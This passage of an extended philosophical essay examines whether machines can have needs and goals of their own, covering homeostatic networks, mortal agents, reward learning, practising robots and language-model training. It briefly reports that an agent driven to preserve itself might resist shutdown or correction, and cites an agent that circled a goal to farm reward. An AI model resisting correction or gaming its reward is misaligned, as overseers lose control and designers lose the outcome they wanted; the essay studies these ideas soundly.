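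In their 2019 article *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that could come to harm. The robots would be made of soft materials with sensors in them, so that they could register damage to their own bodies. Man and Damasio thought a machine with a vulnerable body to look after might develop something like feelings, which would signal how well it was doing and motivate it to do better. They had not built such a robot.

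In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested part of the idea on a neural network without a body. They object that in earlier designs, including Di Paolo's, researchers told a system to keep certain values in a set range and labelled those values "homeostatic", but the system didn't depend on them. That is a little unfair to Di Paolo's robot, since disturbing its units did alter the connections it worked with. But Man and colleagues wanted something stronger, a system whose mistakes could damage its ability to avoid further mistakes.

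Their network sorted pictures of handwritten digits. It had to regulate its *learning rate*, which controls how much its connections change after each example. Too low a rate leaves the network stuck with what it has already learned, and too high a rate makes it erratic. The rate started at 0.005, and at regular intervals, such as every 100 pictures, the program could change it as follows.

1. The network receives a picture and guesses which digit it shows.
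2. A guess of 5 or more makes it possible to raise the learning rate by 0.0005. A guess of 4 or less makes it possible to lower the rate by the same amount.
3. The program trains one trial copy of the network at the new rate and another at the old rate, using the most recent pictures and their labels.
4. The network takes on the new rate only if the copy that used it labels those pictures more accurately.

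Man and colleagues compare this to a person who has to tell coffee from beer and also drink one or the other now and then to keep their alertness at a suitable level.

They then made the task unstable by swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every picture of a 0 might now count as a 9. They compared their network with one that had a fixed learning rate and another whose rate drifted at random, and ran each version 20 times. With no swaps, the fixed network was the most accurate, and their network was only slightly less accurate than it at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the pictures. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 pictures, the fixed network did little better than guessing, while theirs kept improving. The results were similar with pictures of clothing. When calm periods alternated with unstable ones, their network raised its learning rate as the swaps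 increased but tended not to lower it afterwards.

This is good evidence that a network can benefit from adjusting its own learning rate, but not that it benefits from being vulnerable. The fixed network's learning rate stayed at 0.005, which may be too low when the labels change so often. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their design with Adam, a standard method that automatically adjusts the size of each change to a network's weights.

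The published pseudocode has a more basic problem. The learning rate changes according to the digit the network *guesses*, regardless of which digit the picture shows. If the network mistakes a 1 for a 7, it gets the increase that goes with a 7. A person who mistakes beer for coffee gets sleepier, but this network always receives the effect that matches its guess. So misreading a digit can't harm the network, although the design was meant to make such mistakes harmful. The program also tests each change on a copy of the network before applying it, using labels that the researchers supply.

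The network is vulnerable in one real way, because it would stop learning if its learning rate fell to 0. But it would still sort pictures, and learning could restart the next time it classified one as a high digit. Man and colleagues say that "the object of the game is simply to keep playing the game", yet nothing the network does can end the game. *Multi-Scale Temporal Homeostasis Enables Efficient and Robust Neural Networks* (2026) links homeostasis to efficiency and robustness, which are useful to whoever runs a network, whether or not the network needs anything.

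### From staying alive to caring for others

Damasio also co-authored a more ambitious proposal. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial agents that could be damaged or die would cope better with unfamiliar situations and take better care of people. They provide a set of definitions and a plan for simulations, but did not build a robot or run an experiment of their own.

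They call an agent *sensitive* to something in its surroundings if that thing can change how the agent senses, chooses or moves. They call it *mortal* if it can enter a state that it can never leave by its own actions. Most simulated agents in reinforcement learning are not mortal, because when one falls into a pit, the program resets and starts another round. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest many ways to make a simulation harsher. For example, a camera could get less precise as damage builds up, a motor could lose strength, and both moving and computing could use up a limited store of energy.

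Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a mortal agent to do best by keeping its options open. They measure this by the agent's *empowerment*, which is roughly how much its actions influence what happens next and which falls to zero when it dies. Other agents can also widen or narrow its options, so it would often have a reason to keep those agents in good condition. The researchers hope that this would grow into concern for others.

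The simulations they cite don't give that hope much support. In one, two agents each had to keep their internal states in balance to survive. An agent helped its partner only when the partner's needs were part of its own drive; being able to observe the partner's condition wasn't enough. In another, an agent gave up some of its own freedom of movement to give a pet more. It had no explicit instruction to do this, but did so only because the pet's states were among those whose variety it was maximizing. In both cases, the agent showed concern for another because the researchers had included the other's states in its drive or objective. Needing another to be healthy may also produce only temporary care, since a farmer has good reason to keep his ox healthy but may sell it for meat when it can no longer pull a plough.

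### Whose bounds are they?

The designers of all these systems chose the bounds, or at least the process that produced them. The bounds could still be a system's own, since people don't choose their normal body temperature either. That depends on whether anything besides the designer's choice makes the bounds the right ones.

A physical robot in a kitchen has some bounds that no one can change by editing its program. Its engineer may set a motor's temperature limit at 80 degrees, but that limit is wrong if the insulation on the wires melts at 70 and the motor fails. In a purely simulated robot, the motor fails at whatever temperature the program specifies. The table compares both robots with a frog.

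| What happens | Robot in a simulation | Robot in a kitchen | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| It runs out of energy | It stops if the program has a rule for that, and someone can type in more | It stops, and someone can recharge it | It dies |
| A part wears out | Someone can reset a number | Someone has to mend or replace the part | Its body has to heal, or manage without |
| Someone restores last week's version | It carries on as if the week had not happened | Its software goes back a week, but its worn parts stay worn | Nobody can do this |

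The simulated robot, like the invented system with a number called "energy", stops at zero only because somebody wrote a rule to that effect. A frog without food breaks down because its cells use food to keep themselves in repair. This difference is a better reason to conclude that the robot has no needs than the fact that someone can always undo its losses. That fact can't be the whole reason, because a patient on a drip still needs water, even if the nurse who supplies it is certain never to fail.

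The kitchen robot is somewhere in between. When its battery is flat, it can't move, whatever anyone has written. But like any cleaning robot, it stays intact until someone plugs it in.

### The demand that a machine make itself

Some researchers think a machine needs more than a body that can run down if it is to have goals of its own. In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) discuss robots with bodies, sensors and motors, which many people hoped would answer critics like Searle. They agree that a mind needs to be in contact with the world through sensing and movement, but they don't think this is enough, because the features of the world that matter to a robot may still matter only from its designer's point of view.

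Froese and Ziemke propose that a system needs both adaptivity, as Di Paolo described it, and *constitutive autonomy*, which means that the system's own activity produces and maintains it as a distinct individual. Engineers would then have to set up conditions in which an agent could form and keep itself going, instead of designing the finished agent. Froese and Ziemke admit that an engineer who just wants a useful robot may not care about this, but they are interested in machines that could help explain natural minds.

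Self-production needn't be chemical. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, discuss a proposal to build agents around self-sustaining patterns of sensing and moving, much like the habits in Egbert and Barandiaran's model. The biologist Johannes Jaeger (2023) is stricter, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things have goals of their own because they make their own parts, which algorithms don't do. Somebody else always supplies an algorithm's instructions, data and computer, so its goals always come from outside too. It also needs no effort to stay in existence, and someone can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works.

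Jaeger thinks the separation of hardware and software makes this hard to change. Engineers design computers so that the same machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes help specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only if they fold into the right shapes, which depends on conditions the whole cell has to maintain. If genes are like software, they are software that helps build the machine that runs it. Even when a program is put into a robot, it doesn't make the robot's motors or processor. Jaeger accepts that a computer could simulate a cell making itself, but he thinks any such simulation would leave something out.

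Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) develop the argument further in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. They say that algorithms and machines have only purposes that someone imposed on them, and that true motivation can come only from the danger of falling apart. They also argue that before a frog can solve a problem, something has to determine which of the countless features around it are worth responding to. Nobody can list in advance all the features that might matter, so no algorithm could search such a list. What is relevant also depends on what the creature is trying to do, so they conclude that an algorithm, which has no goals of its own, never faces the problem of determining what is relevant.

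The last step of the argument about relevance assumes that machines lack goals, so the argument doesn't independently show that they lack them. The earlier steps may show that no single procedure could identify what is relevant in every possible situation, but frogs can't identify it in every situation either. A frog will starve among dead flies because it responds only to things that move. Natural selection gave frogs a method that usually works for picking out prey, and a machine could get an equally imperfect method from its designer or from training.

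Jaeger's point about storage also needs some qualification. A dried tardigrade, a microscopic animal, can survive for years with almost no metabolism and revive when it gets wet. It would be odd to say that it therefore has no needs when active. Jaeger can fairly reply that an active tardigrade has to keep rebuilding itself, while a running program doesn't. But this shifts the argument from whether a system can be stored to how much work it has to do to stay in existence while running.

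### The functionalist reply

*Functionalism* is the view that having a mind depends on what a system's parts do, not what they are made of. In *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015) reply in this spirit to people who think that only living things can have concerns. The researchers say that a bacterium's state and the natural forces acting on it completely determine what it does, just as a program's state and instructions determine what the program does. Both follow rules, and creatures with a point of view evolved from organisms like bacteria, so following rules can't prevent a program from having a point of view.

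This is a good answer to the idea that a rule-following system can't have goals. It is less effective against Jaeger, who objects that algorithms don't make themselves. Botelho and colleagues try to avoid this objection by requiring only that a system *see itself* as having goals. They wrote a program that starts with no information about its goals and works them out by observing its own behaviour. For example, if it observes itself moving blocks until block A is on block B, it can record that arrangement as its goal and explain its earlier moves as steps towards it. They call the result a "cold" concern, because the program has information about what matters to it without feeling anything.

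But a goal that a system discovers in its own behaviour may have been put there by someone else. If the robot that Ted built to guard his yard could discover goals this way, it could observe itself shooting strangers and record that it aims to keep them out, though the aim would still be Ted's.

A better argument for a functionalist is that making oneself is also a matter of what a system's parts do, so software could do it. In the ecologist Thomas Ray's program Tierra, from the early 1990s, small programs copy themselves into free memory. When the memory fills up, a routine that Ray called the reaper deletes some of them, starting with the oldest and the most prone to errors. A line of programs lasts only if its members keep copying themselves, and some lines evolved ways to use their neighbours' code.

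Jaeger would object that these programs don't make the computer they run on. A functionalist can answer that fish don't make the sea either. The objection then depends largely on whether the computer is part of a program's body or part of its surroundings, and it isn't obvious how to decide. The reaper is a bigger difficulty, since it deletes programs because Ray wrote it to do so, whereas an unfed frog decays without anyone arranging it.

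### Machines that repair or rebuild themselves

A physical machine that maintained its own body would avoid that difficulty, and researchers have taken some early steps towards building one. In *Robot metabolism* (2025), Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University described robots made of motorised bars with magnetic connectors. The bars can join into larger shapes, and a robot can add spare bars to its body, though people still have to make the bars.

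Jaeger thinks real self-manufacture is a long way off, because it would take computing that doesn't separate hardware from software, and materials much easier to reshape than any we have. If it happens at all, he thinks it is more likely to be in a biological laboratory. He also says that a machine would have to build its hardware according to its own goals, which seems too strict a requirement. On his account, organisms have goals because they make themselves, so the first cells can't have needed goals before they started making themselves, and a machine shouldn't need them either.

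It would also be unreasonable to require a machine to make everything it depends on. People can't make their own vitamin C, and an infant depends on others for nearly everything. A robot that repaired most of its own damage but bought its processors from a factory might have needs to a considerable degree. Even if its designers had supplied all its original parts, once it had to find materials and energy to keep those parts from failing, its failures would have consequences for it that no one had to program.

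Engineers have good reason not to build such a machine. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to preserve itself might resist being shut down or corrected. They think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous, but they have not compared the two in an experiment.

Needs would also leave much of the machine's behaviour unexplained. A cleaning robot that rebuilt itself would need metal and electricity, but it wouldn't need a clean floor. Cleaning could still become one of its own goals if its owner supplied parts in return for the work. People often take up goals this way. Someone who cleans offices for a living may have no interest in the offices but still have her own reasons to clean them well.

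## Whether a reward can become an agent's own standard

If an owner gave a self-rebuilding robot spare parts as a reward for cleaning her floors, the robot could use them to rebuild itself. In *reinforcement learning*, which trains machines by trial and error, a reward is only a number, and the machine can use it only to learn. Whoever builds the system decides what earns a high or low number, and the system learns to collect as much reward as it can over time.

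### How failure changes a reward-trained agent

The training is a loop.

1. The agent receives the *state*, which is the information it has about its situation.
2. It chooses an action.
3. It receives a reward, which may be zero or negative, and a new state, which depends partly on what it did.
4. It updates whatever determines its choices, and the loop begins again.

In a common method called Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of this error:

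- R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a cleaning robot receives a reward of 10 for connecting with its charger. From the hall, it has to turn into the kitchen and then drive onto the contacts. The trip ends after the second move, whether or not the robot connects. Its reward estimates for these two moves start at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by half the error.

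| Trip | Result | Estimate for turning into the kitchen | Estimate for driving onto the contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connects | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | Connects | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | Connects | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | Misses | 6.19 | 4.38 |
| 5 | Misses | 5.06 | 2.19 |

The robot never earns a reward for turning into the kitchen, but its estimate for that action rises from the second trip because the turn leads to a place where it has learned to expect a reward. Likewise, the first miss lowers only the estimate for driving onto the contacts, and the estimate for turning into the kitchen starts to fall one trip later. If the misses continue until another action has a higher estimate, the robot will switch to that action. A thermostat, by contrast, behaves the same the next day even if it failed to warm the room all night.

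### Butlin's argument that reward training creates goals

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that reinforcement learning gives a system goals, while training on labelled examples does not. He compares two programs. AlexNet, from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In training, it guessed what each picture showed, received the correct label and adjusted its connections to make that answer more likely. DQN, from 2015, learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

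Butlin starts from Dretske's account of how learning can put an inner state in control of behaviour because of what the state indicates, as when a bird learns to eat red pellets. The image classifier AlexNet seems to satisfy this account too. One of its internal patterns of activity correlates with pictures of pandas, and training makes that pattern produce the answer "panda" because of this correlation. Since AlexNet doesn't seem to be pursuing anything, Butlin concludes that Dretske's account requires too little.

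Calling one picture a panda doesn't affect which picture AlexNet gets next, so it doesn't need to take the effects of its answers into account. DQN's moves do change what appears on the screen, and nobody tells it which move was correct. It may have to make a move that scores nothing to reach a position where it can score. On Butlin's *instrumental view*, a system is an agent if it has learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode of interaction.

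Butlin argues that learning can create a standard of success because, like natural selection, it keeps what has had the right effects. This can give part of a system a function, as selection gave the heart the function of pumping. But when a system learns which sequences of actions lead to reward, we can explain the whole system's behavior by its effects. Butlin thinks this is what it takes to have a goal in a minimal sense.

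On this view, a program that finds the best route on a map supplied by its programmer is not an agent, because it has learned nothing. Nor is a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best, since playing one machine doesn't change what it can do next. DQN remains an agent after engineers switch off its learning, because its moves still result from the right kind of training. But if they train a second network to copy DQN, using its moves as labels, the copy is not an agent, even if it plays exactly as DQN does.

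It is hard to accept that only DQN is trying to score when the copy makes the same moves in the same positions, and those moves change the screen in the same way. Butlin holds that goals depend on history, and he accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first either. He thinks accounts based on what a system is doing now have trouble distinguishing DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. But DQN's outputs, unlike AlexNet's, affect its next input. Someone who relied on that difference would have to count the copy as an agent too, which seems easier to accept than denying that it is trying to score.

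In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that some of these systems can act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their surroundings to predict what would happen if they acted in various ways.

An agent's standard can also differ from what its designer wanted. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a 1998 study by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who trained an agent to steer a bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. It learned to ride around the goal at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely without arriving. This counted as success under the reward formula, even though its designers wanted it to reach the goal. So a reward-trained agent's success doesn't depend entirely on what its designers intend, but it does depend on a formula they chose.

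### Who evaluates, and by what criteria

Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and where its criteria come from. These two questions are useful for comparing reinforcement learning with other methods. The table gives Rafiee and Sutton's answers.

| Method | Does the system evaluate its own behaviour? | Where do the criteria come from? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning, as in AlexNet | No, it depends on labels that people provide | The people who label the examples |
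| Planning | Only by a yes-or-no check on conditions fixed in advance | Whoever specifies the goal |
| Control, as in a thermostat | Yes, by how far it is from its target at the moment | Whoever sets the target |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, by what its actions lead to over time | Whoever writes the reward function |

They consider reinforcement learning a significant advance on the first question but not on the second. A thermostat can detect only that the room is too cold now, while a reward-trained agent can learn that an action that seemed harmless caused a problem ten steps later.

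Their answer to the first question may be slightly generous. In the textbook picture, something outside the agent calculates the reward, and the agent's own evaluations are only estimates of what it will receive. Butlin's slides, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, add that in the simplest kind of training a network doesn't process its reward. The network receives an input and produces an output, and the training program then uses the reward to change the network's connections. The slides are about whether anything could feel good or bad to an AI system, but the point also matters for error sensitivity. The network and its training program together respond to failure, but the network itself may never receive any information that its action failed.

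This isn't true of every system. Some networks receive their earlier rewards as part of their input, so a poor result can directly affect their next action. The Go-playing program AlphaGo uses a network to evaluate positions it might reach, even when it is no longer learning.

### Rewards for curiosity and tasks the agent sets itself

Researchers have tried to make the criteria depend less on the designer. One way is to reward an agent for *learning progress*, which is how much its predictions improve. If its error in predicting how a ball will roll falls from 0.40 to 0.25, it receives a reward of 0.15. Once it can predict the ball well, it gets no more reward for doing so, which gives it a reason to look for something else to learn. An agent rewarded for bad predictions might instead spend all its time watching static on a television, which nobody can predict. A reward for learning progress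 avoids this because the agent's error in predicting static never falls.

Someone chose to count a decrease in error as success, even though nobody told the agent to study balls and its designer may not know what it will study next. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a reward as intrinsic if it is computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. This definition restricts the information used to calculate the reward, so a formula can meet it no matter who wrote it.

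Other agents set their own tasks. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) describes an approach in which a goal is a value that the agent supplies to a reward function. A robot arm might choose a point on a table and earn more reward the closer its hand gets to it, but the arm doesn't decide that closer is better. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* gives a different formula for each of the four kinds of goal in its title. Simulated robots could use these formulas to learn goals they had generated themselves, but the designers had already defined success for each kind.

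An agent can learn from a miss by treating it as a success at something else. In a method that Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, a robot arm that pushes a block to the wrong place stores the attempt both as a failure to reach the original goal and as an example of how to get the block to where it ended up. If the arm stored only the second version, it could never fail, like a person who counts whatever her hand lands on as what she was reaching for. The method avoids this problem by also keeping the record of the miss.

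*Active inference*, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, does not use a separate reward. An agent has a model of what it is likely to observe, and it acts to minimize surprise. If a robot's model gives a high probability to a well-charged battery, a low reading is surprising, so the robot goes to its charger. *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to propose a minimal kind of agency that researchers could check for in AI systems. But we still need to explain why the model expects a full battery rather than a flat one. A forum post, *refinement of active inference agency ontology*, describes a version that specifies the intended states within the agent's model instead of through a reward function. An engineer who builds such an agent still has to specify its goal.

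*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) concludes that adding curiosity only replaces "one human-designed objective with another", so the agent's standard still comes from its designers. It is right that people design the formulas for curiosity. But a person who takes up chess because she is bored didn't choose to be capable of boredom either. If she can still have goals of her own, we can't rule them out for a curious machine just because it didn't choose its most general standard.

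### Robots that practise

Perhaps these agents lack a body with which they can really fail. Several recent robots learn from their own physical mistakes, so they show what a body adds.

In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained robots on eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring and making orange juice. The robots first copied people who operated them remotely, then improved by practising. Two systems that only imitated people succeeded in 45.3% and 67.8% of attempts on average. Learning from batches of the robots' own recorded attempts raised the average to 91.8%, and after some further practice the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test attempts. One robot then served juice in a shopping mall for about seven hours without failing.

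In all but one of the tasks, a person watched each practice attempt and pressed a key if it succeeded, which gave the robot a reward of 1. Otherwise it got 0, apart from small penalties for slow or jerky movements. In the remaining task, pushing a block into position, a formula scored the robot by the block's distance from its target position.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, built more of the evaluation into the system. They used attempts labelled as successes or failures to train a *value function*, a network that uses the robot's camera images to predict how many steps remain before it finishes the task. The predicted number rises when the robot makes a mistake, so changes in the prediction can be used in training to identify which actions helped and which did harm. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled how much the robot got done in a given time and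 roughly halved its failures, and a robot trained this way made espresso for 13 hours straight.

Robots can also learn from failed attempts. *Failing Forward* (2026) trained a robot arm on 50 successful or corrected attempts at picking up a yellow cube and 50 failed ones. Over 50 trials, the arm succeeded 92% of the time when it used what it had learned from the failures to guide its movements, and 50% of the time when it didn't. In *F4R* (2026), a software agent finds and diagnoses failures in recordings, and the system then reconstructs those situations in simulation so the robot can practise them. Across four tasks, this raised success under unfamiliar conditions to 90%, 18.75 percentage points higher than a comparison method with the same budget.

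These robots have bodies, fail in the physical world and improve as a result. A coffee spill is a physical fact, but it counts as a failure only because it is labeled as one. If the person training the robot rewarded spills instead, the same arm would get better at spilling, and nothing about its body would make that the wrong thing to learn. Someone could also train a dog to knock over cups, but only by using something the dog already wants, such as food or affection. Automatic diagnosis of the kind in *F4R* makes a robot more sensitive to its errors but doesn't make the standard its own.

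### Evolution set human rewards too

Food and affection work as rewards for a dog because of how its ancestors evolved, and the same is true of many human rewards. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) introduced a way to study this with computers, and they later developed the method with Jonathan Sorg. A program tries many reward functions. Each agent learns from one of them during its lifetime, and the program then scores that whole lifetime by a separate measure, *fitness*, which represents reproductive success. The best reward function is the one whose agents have the highest expected fitness.

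The best reward need not be for fitness itself. Exploring, for example, may help an animal find food in the long run even if it finds none today. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, the later paper by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews evidence that evolution built curiosity into animals in this way. Monkeys will work for hours on mechanical puzzles for no external reward. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore a new place than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to do it. If animals had merely learned that exploring leads to food, their interest should fade when exploring stopped producing any, but it lasts. Singh and his colleagues conclude that there is no sharp line between intrinsic and extrinsic rewards, which differ by degree in how directly the rewarded behaviour leads to evolutionary success.

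This gives defenders of machine goals an argument.

1. If a standard that comes from outside an agent can't be its own, then a person's hunger and curiosity are not her own, since natural selection gave them to her.
2. A person's hunger and curiosity are her own.
3. So a standard can be an agent's own even if it came from outside.

The argument removes an objection, but it doesn't show that the coffee robot's standard is its own, just as showing that some immigrants are citizens doesn't show that all of them are. Critics now need to find a difference between people and the robot other than who or what came first.

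An animal's appetite might be its own in a way that a robot's reward is not, because engineers have purposes and natural selection has none. Two physically identical creatures could then differ in whether their goals are their own, as with Dennett's survival robot. How quickly a goal can be changed doesn't seem to determine whose it is. An engineer can rewrite a robot's reward in a minute, whereas evolution takes many generations to change an appetite, but a drug can reduce someone's appetite within days, and the smaller appetite is still hers.

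### The organisational reply

Hamidi and Deacon offer a better answer. They trace an animal's rewards to the states its body has to maintain, and those states to evolution. They argue that the explanation must go beyond evolution, because evolution has no goals and can begin only when there are already things that survive and copy themselves. They think the explanation ends with a system that works to hold itself together when it would otherwise fall apart.

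Their simplest example is a hypothetical chemical system with two processes. In the first, molecules help to produce each other, and in the second, molecules assemble themselves into a container. Either process alone would soon use up the conditions it depends on. But if the first process also makes the material for the second, the container forms around the reaction and restrains it. When the container breaks, the reaction starts again and rebuilds it. The system can succeed or fail at persisting, and no designer or earlier process has to supply that standard.

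An animal's reward does differ from a robot's. A taste for sugar can be bad for the animal that has it, because the animal's body has needs that the taste may not serve. The coffee robot has no such needs, so a badly chosen reward is bad for the customer or the café, not for the robot.

Hamidi and Deacon add a mathematical reason to doubt that a reward could be an animal's whole standard. They are responding to the *reward hypothesis*, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes as the idea that all goals can be well thought of as maximising a reward signal. The body sets limits, and a limit behaves differently from a quantity to maximise. Suppose each trip for food brings an animal 10 units and carries a 10% risk of death, while staying at home brings nothing and carries no risk. If the animal has to keep its average risk to 5%, it does best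 by going out half the time. If we replace the limit with a penalty for risk, each trip gives a reward of 10 minus that penalty. When the penalty is less than 10, the animal gets the most reward by always going out, and when it is more than 10, by never going out. When it is exactly 10, every choice gives the same reward, so no penalty makes going out half the time the single best choice. This doesn't set animals apart from machines, because engineers can also train a system with a limit separate from its reward.

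The organisational reply also has limits. Hamidi and Deacon admit they have not shown how processes like those in their chemical example could operate in a brain. They also acknowledge that their minimal kind of agency is necessary for human agency but not sufficient.

Goals that have little to do with staying alive raise another difficulty. Animals that lack nothing will work eagerly for electrical stimulation of the brain. If a goal is an animal's own only when it helps to maintain the animal, then a rat pressing a lever for stimulation is not pursuing its own goal, and it is hard to say whose goal it is. But if the goal is the rat's own simply because the rat is a living thing with needs, then a reward doesn't have to serve an agent's needs to be the agent's own goal. Making coffee could then be a self-maintaining robot's own goal, even if the goal was assigned and coffee did nothing for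 the robot.

In his slides, Butlin replies to the related claim that only living, self-maintaining things have the interests that good and bad experiences require. He points out that animals have such experiences about events outside themselves, including reproduction, and that a non-living system could copy the internal processes involved. His argument is reasonable if experience depends only on what happens inside a system, but it is weaker when applied to goals, because whether an outcome is good for an animal also depends on what its body needs.

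### Desires without needs

Some philosophers would say that needs are irrelevant. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* discusses Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's theory that intrinsic desires are states of a reward-based learning system. In the paper's example, Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. Seeing her smile makes his brain more likely to release a learning signal, which strengthens the connection between seeing that step and making that response. On this theory, something is an object of desire because of its role in learning, however it acquired that role.

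The theory applies differently to the two practising robots. When one of Lei and colleagues' robots finishes folding a box, its reward comes from the operator's keypress, and nothing in the robot has to recognise that the box is folded. It would be odd to say that the robot wants a folded box. Amin and colleagues' value function estimates from the camera images how close the robot is to finishing, and these estimates help determine which actions the training strengthens. That is more like Louis and the smile, even though the value function learned from labels that people provided.

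If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, an assigned reward can become an agent's own once it is part of how the agent learns. But in an ordinary reward-trained agent, a learned value depends heavily on the reward that produced it. In the table of trips to the charger, two misses wipe out most of what the robot had learned to expect. A child who takes up the piano for the sweets her parents give her may keep playing for years after the sweets stop, because she has other things to play for, such as the music, her friends' admiration or the pleasure of getting better. The robot has only the one reward, so if it keeps learning after the reward stops, it will eventually lose its preference for the charger.

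### Where the agent ends

All of this assumes that we know what counts as outside the agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we have to choose what does. Their conditions for agency are much like Barandiaran and colleagues', and they claim that whether a system meets them depends on a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices about where to draw the agent's boundary, which causes to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal and which changes count as adapting.

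Whether an agent's reward comes from inside or outside depends on where we draw the agent's boundary. If the agent is only the network that picks the actions, its reward always comes from outside. If the agent is the whole robot, including a program that calculates the reward, the reward comes from inside. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about animals, noting that the part of the brain that learns from reward receives its reward signals from other parts of the same animal. Rafiee and Sutton's question about where the criteria come from therefore can't be answered until we say what the agent is.

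Abel and colleagues point out that any behaviour is consistent with a reward function that gives zero for everything, since every action is then equally good. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, and a broken thermostat stuck at 20 could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20. Excluding these descriptions requires a further principle, and they think the choice of principle is arbitrary. They suggest Dennett's test of which description is most useful as one possibility, but they leave open how to choose the principle and don't formally prove their argument.

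They are right that a choice is necessary, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. A reward of zero for everything fits whatever the robot does, so we can't use it to predict behaviour. If the robot's goal is to reach the charger, we can predict that it will keep looking when someone moves the charger. Abel and colleagues themselves note that their claims about reward and behaviour hold only when nobody intervenes.

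Barandiaran and colleagues would also object that a living thing draws its own boundary. Abel and colleagues mention Niels Bohr's example of a person with a stick, which we might count as part of her or as part of her surroundings. She can live without the stick but not without her liver, which gives us a reason to count the liver as part of her that doesn't depend on our interests. The coffee robot doesn't maintain any of its parts, so we have no such reason to include or exclude the program that calculates its reward. We could even draw the boundary around the robot and the person at the keyboard together, but that pair would have a standard of its own only because the person has one.

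## Language models and the agents built on them

A language model gets most of its abilities by learning to predict text that people have written, without a body and without anyone scoring its attempts. Developers then train it on people's ratings of its answers and, increasingly, on whether its actions get results. Each kind of training has its own standard of success, and a model can meet one and fail another.

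### For whom is a wrong prediction a failure?

Language models read and write *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, a program repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

1. It gives the model the beginning of a text, such as "Elephants don't play".
2. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The program looks up the token that does come next, which here is "chess", and calculates the *loss*. This is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to that token.
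4. It makes a small change to each of the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

If the model assigned "chess" a probability of 0.25, the loss is about 1.39. It would be 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 at 0.01. The example comes from *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024), which reports that GPT-3, a 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

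A language model's predictions are scored against the text, whether or not the text is true. If a text says that elephants lay eggs, the model reduces its loss by predicting "eggs". Even the best possible prediction can have a loss. If a quarter of the sentences that begin "Elephants don't play" continue with "chess", the best probability to give "chess" is 0.25, and the loss is still 1.39 when "chess" comes next.

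A high loss may disappoint the people who wanted a good predictor, but it is hard to see how it could be a failure for the model itself. The training program calculates the loss and uses it to change the model, which never receives it as an input. After training, the parameters stay fixed and nobody needs to calculate a loss. A poor predictor also lasts as long on a disk as a good one.

In Butlin's terms, this stage is more like the training of AlexNet, which classifies pictures, than that of DQN, which plays games. The next words of a training text stay the same whatever the model predicts, so training never rewards a prediction for its effect on later text. When the model writes, each token it produces becomes part of its input for the next one, and an early mistake can spoil the rest of an answer. But predicting other people's text did not train it to choose tokens for their effect on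 what follows.

### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether language models meet the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009. They conclude that the models do not meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet that of interactional asymmetry. Their revised paper, which now covers models from 2025, reaches the same conclusion.

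A bacterium produces the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, whereas engineers produce and maintain a language model, and using the model does not change its parameters. Barandiaran and Almendros also find it hard to say what would count as the individual in a language model. It might be the text passing through the model, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs.

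On normativity, they argue that a model's existence is not precarious and that its loss function comes entirely from outside. They add that a model can often identify its own mistakes when prompted to look for them, but does not do so unprompted.

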